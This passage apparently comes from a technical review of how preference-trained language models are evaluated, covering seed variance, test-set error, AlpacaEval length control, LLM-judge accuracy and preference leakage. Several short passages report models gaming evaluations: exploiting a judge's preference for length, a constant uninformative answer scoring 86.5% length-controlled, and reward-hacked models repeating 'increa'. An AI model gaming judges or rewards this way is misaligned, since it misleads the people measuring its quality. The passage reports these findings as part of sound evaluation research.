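These figures differ by a factor of ten, partly because they describe different kinds of scores. *The Illusion of Diversity* averages over six benchmarks, which smooths out much of the noise. *What Broke & Why* calculates that, with its standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the same formula gives only one seed for a 2-point gain, but a single run isn't enough to estimate the standard deviation. Developers therefore have to measure the variation on their own task instead of relying on a figure from another paper.

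There is little evidence that online runs always vary more than offline ones. SGRPO's standard deviation in Li's experiments was smaller than either estimate for DPO. *SD-Search* describes a model trained with SFT as slightly more stable than two trained with reinforcement learning, but the standard deviations are 0.7 and 0.8 points. With five seeds, the variances would have to differ almost tenfold for the difference to be convincing. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that adding DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed, while its effect on a later GRPO stage depended on the model and the measure.

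Offline training can also fail on an occasional seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used SFT to train a large Qwen model to reason in Greek, and their three seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The model from the low-scoring run gave no answer in the requested form on 41% of the problems, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. If one run in three fails this way, all three seeds in an experiment will succeed 30% of the time, and the problem will go unnoticed. An average with a standard deviation summarizes such results poorly, since no run came close to the average of 73.8.

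### Training variance and test-set error

The standard error over test problems measures how much a score would change with another set of similar problems, while the standard deviation over seeds measures how much it would change with another training run. For their Greek model, Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard error of ±3.4 points, but the scores from three seeds covered a range of 7.7 points. Every difference they had attributed to better data or a better training schedule was smaller than that range.

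Adding seeds doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of test problems. Every run is scored on the same problems, so if they happen to be unusually easy, every run scores too high. On GSM8K's 1,319 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of 1.4 points. More problems would reduce this error but wouldn't show whether a training run was lucky.

*Why2Speak* (2026) measures behavioral dependence in models trained with reinforcement learning on two rewards, with three seeds for each. For one reward, the results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each effect was statistically significant against that run's own controls, but the second had the opposite sign from the other two, so a paper with only that run could have reported a significant effect in the wrong direction.

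The two kinds of error partly overlap, because two runs that are equally good at this kind of problem can still score differently on a finite test. Suppose that on 9% of the GSM8K problems, one run is right and the other is wrong. Their scores will typically differ enough to give a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The standard deviations of 0.60 for ORPO and 0.57 for SGRPO could therefore come entirely from the limited size of the test.

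Test-set error also undermines some of Li's results on other benchmarks. After training on GSM8K, five methods scored within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems, and SimPO rose from last place to second. At an accuracy of 27%, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the differences are too small to rank the methods.

In the comparison of eight tuned offline methods, each chat score had a standard error of about 0.8 points from the prompts alone. If seeds added a standard deviation of 1 point, less than half of what Li found for DPO, the total standard error would be 1.3 points. The margin of error on a difference between two methods would then be about 3.5 points, much more than ORPO's 1.4-point lead over DPO in that comparison.

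### Comparing methods seed by seed

Researchers can use fewer seeds if they train two methods with the same seeds and compare the results pair by pair. A data order that helps one method often helps the other, and taking the difference within each pair removes this shared effect.

*The Illusion of Diversity* trained GRPO and a new method, VEPO, with the same three seeds. On the 1.5B model, VEPO led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, an average of 2.2. The standard error of that average is 0.44 points in an unpaired comparison and 0.10 when runs are paired by seed. Pairing lowers the p-value from about 0.009 to 0.002. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) similarly measured DPO's gain over SFT within each of five seeds. The gain on its main score averaged 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010.

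Huang and colleagues used a similar design to compare ordinary reward models with the reward implied by a DPO model. They trained both models on the preference pairs in the same order. DPO was less accurate on held-out pairs at all three model sizes and across the four seeds.

Li's software also gives every offline method the same data order for a given seed, now that the sampler works. A paired test of the twenty losses would therefore need no new training, only the five separate scores behind each average. Pairing might not help much in every case, because ORPO's scores varied too little across seeds to have followed DPO's closely. Most of the uncertainty in that comparison comes from DPO, and running DPO with more seeds would reduce it with the least compute. Twenty more seeds would take about 7 GPU-hours and improve all 19 comparisons with DPO.

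## Win rates from language-model judges: the case of AlpacaEval

Extra seeds show how much a method's score varies between training runs, but not whether a higher score means better answers. Open-ended chat has no answer key, so most of the chat results so far come from a language model that compares two answers and picks the better one. AlpacaEval 2 is the most common test of this kind.

### From prompt to score

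AlpacaEval uses a fixed set of 805 instructions that represent what people asked in the public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. The evaluated model and a baseline, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, receives the instruction and both answers, in random order, and returns the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. For example, if they are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 on three instructions, the win rate is 40%.

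AlpacaEval compares each method with GPT-4 Turbo rather than comparing the methods directly. GPT-4 Turbo easily beats most small models, which makes differences between methods harder to detect. Suppose one method would win 55% of direct comparisons with another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the weaker method wins 25% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, the stronger one wins 29%. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 2,000 prompts if the two sets of results are independent, while a direct comparison takes about 780.

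The score also depends on the choice of opponent and judge. Yang and colleagues used two versions of GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 Turbo, so their AlpacaEval 2 scores are not comparable with scores against GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tried three judges on the same five models. Mistral Large's win rate was 33% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 28% with Claude 3 Opus and 46% when it judged itself. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order, but these models differed far more in quality than models trained with two versions of DPO do.

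### Controlling for length

AlpacaEval did not correct for length at first, because people in its designers' data also preferred longer answers. The public leaderboard later showed that models could exploit this preference much more with the language-model judge than they probably could with people. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

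Their correction predicts what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. For each evaluated model, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general strength relative to the opponent, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how much length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so an answer three standard deviations longer gets hardly more credit than one two standard deviations longer. The last term accounts for instructions that are easier or harder for the opponent. Its difficulty values $\gamma_x$ come from one regression over all models on the leaderboard, so adding a new model doesn't change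 the old scores.

The length-controlled win rate leaves out the middle term and averages over the instructions:

$$100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\theta + \psi\,\gamma_x)\big].$$

Suppose $\theta = -0.5$, $\phi = 1$ and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. If we ignore difficulty, the raw win rate is $\sigma(-0.5 + 0.76)$, or 56%. The length-controlled rate is $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 38%, so the model beats its opponent only because it writes more.

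Correcting for length matters a good deal for preference-trained models. A Mistral model trained with DPO, whose leaderboard entry also used best-of-16, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, compared with 23.6% for an early GPT-4, but its answers were almost twice as long. With length control, its win rate fell to 30.0% and GPT-4's rose to 38.1%. Dubois and colleagues found that open models trained with RLHF dropped the most in rank.

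The paper gives two kinds of evidence that the corrected score is better. The first is the verbosity test, in which GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The improvement was smaller for some other models. Claude 2.1's win rate ranged from 9.2% to 24.4% before the correction and from 18.2% to 30.3% after it, although some of the remaining variation may reflect a real difference in quality.

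The other evidence is that the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The p-value for this increase was 0.07. A correlation of 0.98 is also weak evidence that the test can detect small differences, because a test can rank dozens of weak and strong models nearly correctly and still fail to separate two 8-billion-parameter models trained with different losses.

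The regression can't separate wins due to length from wins due to the extra useful information in a longer answer. If a model writes at length mainly when it has more to explain, length control may remove credit for the useful content. The correction can also be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters except where they were much better than the opponent's and about as long. The shortened answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but length control raised it to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi$ lowered the length-controlled score to 12.2%, still above the raw win rate. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% for a model that gave the same uninformative answer to every instruction.

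A high score can mislead even when no one is trying to cheat. In an Interconnects post on Ai2's PPO models, one of the researchers wrote that the models scored highly on length-controlled AlpacaEval but were still "extremely yappy" and a little unhinged. This can happen because length control removes the credit for extra length but does not penalize it, so a rambling model can keep a high score even if its users would prefer shorter answers.

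### A judge that is right 70% of the time

In Google's ranking of RLHF algorithms, Spangher and colleagues compared each trained model with the SFT model on 200 prompts and estimated that their judge was 70% accurate. The number of prompts and the judge's accuracy both limit what the win rates can show.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between true and observed scores. Let $\theta$ now be the share of prompts on which people would prefer the trained model. Suppose the judge recognizes a true win with probability $q_1$ and a true loss with probability $q_0$. The expected win rate is

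$$\theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

If the errors are symmetric, with $q_1 = q_0 = 0.7$, a true win rate of 60% appears as $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3$, or 54%. With 200 prompts the standard error is 3.5 points, so 54% is barely more than one standard error above a tie.

Spangher and colleagues chose 200 prompts to get 80% power. That is about the right number for detecting a true win rate of 60% with a perfect judge. With a 70% accurate judge, the power falls to about 20%. The number of prompts needed to distinguish a win rate from 50% grows quickly as accuracy falls:

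| Judge accuracy | 60% appears as | Prompts needed | 55% appears as | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 190 | 55% | 780 |
| 90% | 58% | 300 | 54% | 1,220 |
| 80% | 56% | 540 | 53% | 2,180 |
| 70% | 54% | 1,220 | 52% | 4,900 |

(The calculation uses a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power, and counts each verdict as a win or a loss.)

The assumption of symmetric errors doesn't fit all of Google's results. If a judge is wrong 30% of the time, whichever answer is better, even a model that always gave the better answer would win only 70% on average. GRPO won 75% in summarization. Luck could account for the extra 5 points, but the judge may also have been more accurate on GRPO's summaries than on average, or biased in their favor. On the same task, GRPO won only 65% when scored by the 2-billion-parameter reward model, one point less than IPO, but six points more than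 IPO when scored by the 7-billion-parameter judge.

Asymmetric errors are worse because they bias the win rate, and adding prompts only makes the biased estimate look more certain. Suppose a judge favors long answers and the trained model writes longer ones than the SFT model, so the judge recognizes 90% of the trained model's true wins but only 60% of its true losses. If the two models are equally good, the trained model's expected win rate is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4$, or 65%, instead of 50%.

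With some human labels, one can estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ and solve the equation for the true win rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed win rate. For $\hat p = 0.54$ this returns 60%, but dividing by 0.4 also raises the standard error from 3.5 to 8.8 points. Estimating $q_0$ and $q_1$ adds more uncertainty. With 200 human labels, half on true wins and half on true losses, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives a standard error of about 12 points. Using the same 200 labels to measure the win rate directly would give one of 3.5.

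If the judge is 90% accurate in both directions and scores a very large number of prompts, the same 200 labels can give a standard error as low as 2.7 points. The correction is therefore most useful when the judge is accurate.

The correction can also fail when researchers reuse one set of human labels for several models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ for a judge that graded biology answers. The value was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for another's, which is close to guessing. Applying one model's error rates to both could make the corrected comparison favor the worse model with high confidence. Offline and online training often produce answers of different length and style, so a judge may well make different errors on each.

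### How accurate judges were in 2026

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on several sets of comparisons. MT-Bench contains expert preferences between chat answers, while JudgeBench contains answers that are objectively right or wrong. Agreement with the reference labels is given as a percentage and excludes ties on MT-Bench. Position bias is the difference, in percentage points, between 50% and the share of wins for the answer shown first.

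| Judge | Agreement, MT-Bench | Agreement, JudgeBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 96.4 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8 | 95.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 66.7 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0 | 64.5 | 19.2 |

All 21 judges, from small 2024 models to leading 2026 ones, agreed with the experts on 79 to 85% of MT-Bench comparisons. The range may be this narrow because people disagree about the labels, which limits how much a better judge can raise its agreement. *MindTailor* (2026) reports that, in the original MT-Bench work, people agreed with one another about 81% of the time when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included.

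Judges differed much more on objective correctness. GPT-4o, which several of the preference-training papers used as a judge, agreed with only two thirds of the JudgeBench labels. A model that learns to write confident wrong answers might raise its win rate with a judge like GPT-4o but lower it with a stronger one.

Norman and colleagues prefer Cohen's kappa to percentage agreement. Kappa is $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap between kappa and percentage agreement to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. But with $p_e$ at one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Most of the gap probably comes from ties, which the percentages exclude and kappa appears to include.

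Repeating the evaluation does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time, with a reliability of 0.99, yet had the largest position bias of all. Judging each pair in both orders reveals the bias, and averaging the two verdicts cancels much of it. AlpacaEval's random order prevents the bias from favoring one model on average, but the bias still adds noise.

Length may now affect verdicts less than it used to. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length differences and verdicts for any of the 21 judges, but they used only one judge prompt and warn against generalizing. They also measured length differences between existing answers, whereas Dubois and colleagues deliberately changed the length, which is a stronger test. Formatting can still affect verdicts. In a small check of 30 pairs, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that four of five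 judges preferred answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, more often than human readers did.

### Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and checkable answers

Arena-Hard works like AlpacaEval but has 500 difficult questions. Its ranking of models has a 96.7% correlation with human votes on hard prompts. It has fewer questions than AlpacaEval, so its standard error is larger, about 2.2 points near a win rate of 50%. Its style-controlled score adjusts for formatting as well as length.

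When MT-Bench is used to benchmark trained models, the judge scores each answer in a short conversation out of 10, and the result is the average. Unlike AlpacaEval, this method needs no opponent model, but strong models tend to get similar scores.

Yang and colleagues ran all three benchmarks with GPT-4o as judge. Their results show how much the advantage of online over offline DPO depends on the measure:

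| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B: offline DPO | Online DPO | Lead | Qwen2.5 7B: offline DPO | Online DPO | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 18.2 | 43.8 | +25.6 | 37.2 | 48.3 | +11.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 25.2 | 40.0 | +14.8 | 36.8 | 46.6 | +9.8 |
| Arena-Hard, raw | 28.9 | 38.0 | +9.1 | 49.0 | 53.7 | +4.7 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 30.9 | 32.1 | +1.2 | 47.2 | 48.4 | +1.2 |
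| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.94 | 7.33 | +0.39 | 7.83 | 7.51 | −0.32 |

On Arena-Hard, most of the lead disappeared with style control, and the remaining 1.2 points could easily be due to chance. Offline SimPO scored slightly higher than online DPO on that measure with both models. PPO kept more of its lead, scoring 4.4 points above offline DPO on Llama and 2.0 points above it on Qwen. On Qwen, offline DPO had the best MT-Bench score of the methods tested, and online DPO scored below the SFT model's 7.71.

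These results don't prove that the online advantage is only a matter of style, since good formatting can make an answer more useful. But a paper that reported only the raw AlpacaEval score would give a much more favorable picture of online training than one that reported style-controlled Arena-Hard.

These benchmarks are meant to predict human judgment, which remains the standard. Human judgment is too expensive to collect for every training run, and people can be swayed by appearance or miss factual errors. Mathematics and programming tasks can be scored without a judge, but they can't measure whether a summary is clear or advice is tactful, which is much of what preference data cover.

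Researchers still used several of these measures in 2026. Zhang and colleagues reported AlpacaEval 2 scores, Oh and colleagues calculated win rates with other judges, as did Asghari and colleagues, and Li used mathematics problems. *MindTailor*, a system for emotional support, used three judges from different developers. Any two judges agreed on 82 to 91% of comparisons when neither called a tie, but on only 66 to 76% when ties counted.

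Using several judges can reduce bias if they make different mistakes. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human ratings better than one large judge. However, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that models make more similar mistakes as they get more capable, which would make such panels less useful over time.

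### When the labeler and the judge are related

Many of the offline comparisons use the UltraFeedback dataset, whose preference labels come from GPT-4. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard also usually use a GPT-4 model as the judge. A model trained on UltraFeedback may learn to produce responses that GPT-4 rates highly, including traits that people don't care about, and then score higher in the evaluation because of those traits.

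*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect. In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against each other. The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate when its own teacher judges exceeds its average win rate over two judges.

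For Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. At that score, a student that averages a 50% win rate over the two judges would win about 62% of comparisons judged by its teacher and 38% of those judged by the other model. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero.

Preference training produced a smaller effect. Li and colleagues first trained a student on human-written answers, then had it write two responses to each prompt. GPT-4o or Gemini labeled the pairs, and DPO trained the student on them. The leakage score fell to 5.2%, which means the same student would have a win rate of about 53% with the related judge and 47% with the other. That gap is still as large as many of the reported differences between offline methods. But the result comes from one pair of labelers, and the score varied by benchmark, with 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2.

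Choosing a different judge from the same developer doesn't fully solve the problem. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the training answers and GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students, the score was 8.9%. With the older judges GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, it was 2.8%.

The judges could not reliably identify their own student models' answers. A small text classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82% of the time, so the answers carried recognizable traces of the teacher. Rewriting the answers to remove differences in style cut one leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

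How much this bias matters depends on the baseline. If DPO and SimPO train on the same GPT-4 labels, both benefit and much of the bias cancels. It does not cancel when the baseline is an SFT model that never saw the labels, or an online method whose reward model was trained on human labels. In those comparisons, a judge from an unrelated model family is a necessary check.

### What a win rate leaves out

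Evaluations should report average response length alongside the win rate, even when the win rate is length-controlled. Two models can both score 40% although one writes twice as much, and longer answers take more time to read and more compute to generate. Length also helps identify failed runs, such as the PPO model that gave very short dialogue answers in the experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues.

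AlpacaEval's instructions are relatively simple and all in English, so its win rates may not show a loss of other abilities, such as the drop in mathematics performance after Meta's online DPO run on open-ended instructions. Testing the starting model and the trained model on mathematics, programming and factual questions would show such losses, and most of these tests don't need a judge.

A win rate based on one answer per prompt also doesn't measure variety. Suppose two models each win 60% of comparisons on a request for a short story, but one writes a different story each time and the other always writes the same one. A user who asks for five ideas would find the second model much less useful. Best-of-N sampling also wouldn't improve its results, because all N samples would be the same.

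Spangher and colleagues saw an extreme form of this, where some models got high rewards for repetitive output. One model answered a request for a summary by repeating the fragment "increa". A judge can catch gibberish like this in a single answer, but it can't tell from one answer whether the model gives the same fluent response every time. Detecting that requires several samples per prompt and a measure of how much they differ, such as the share of word sequences that appear in only one of them.
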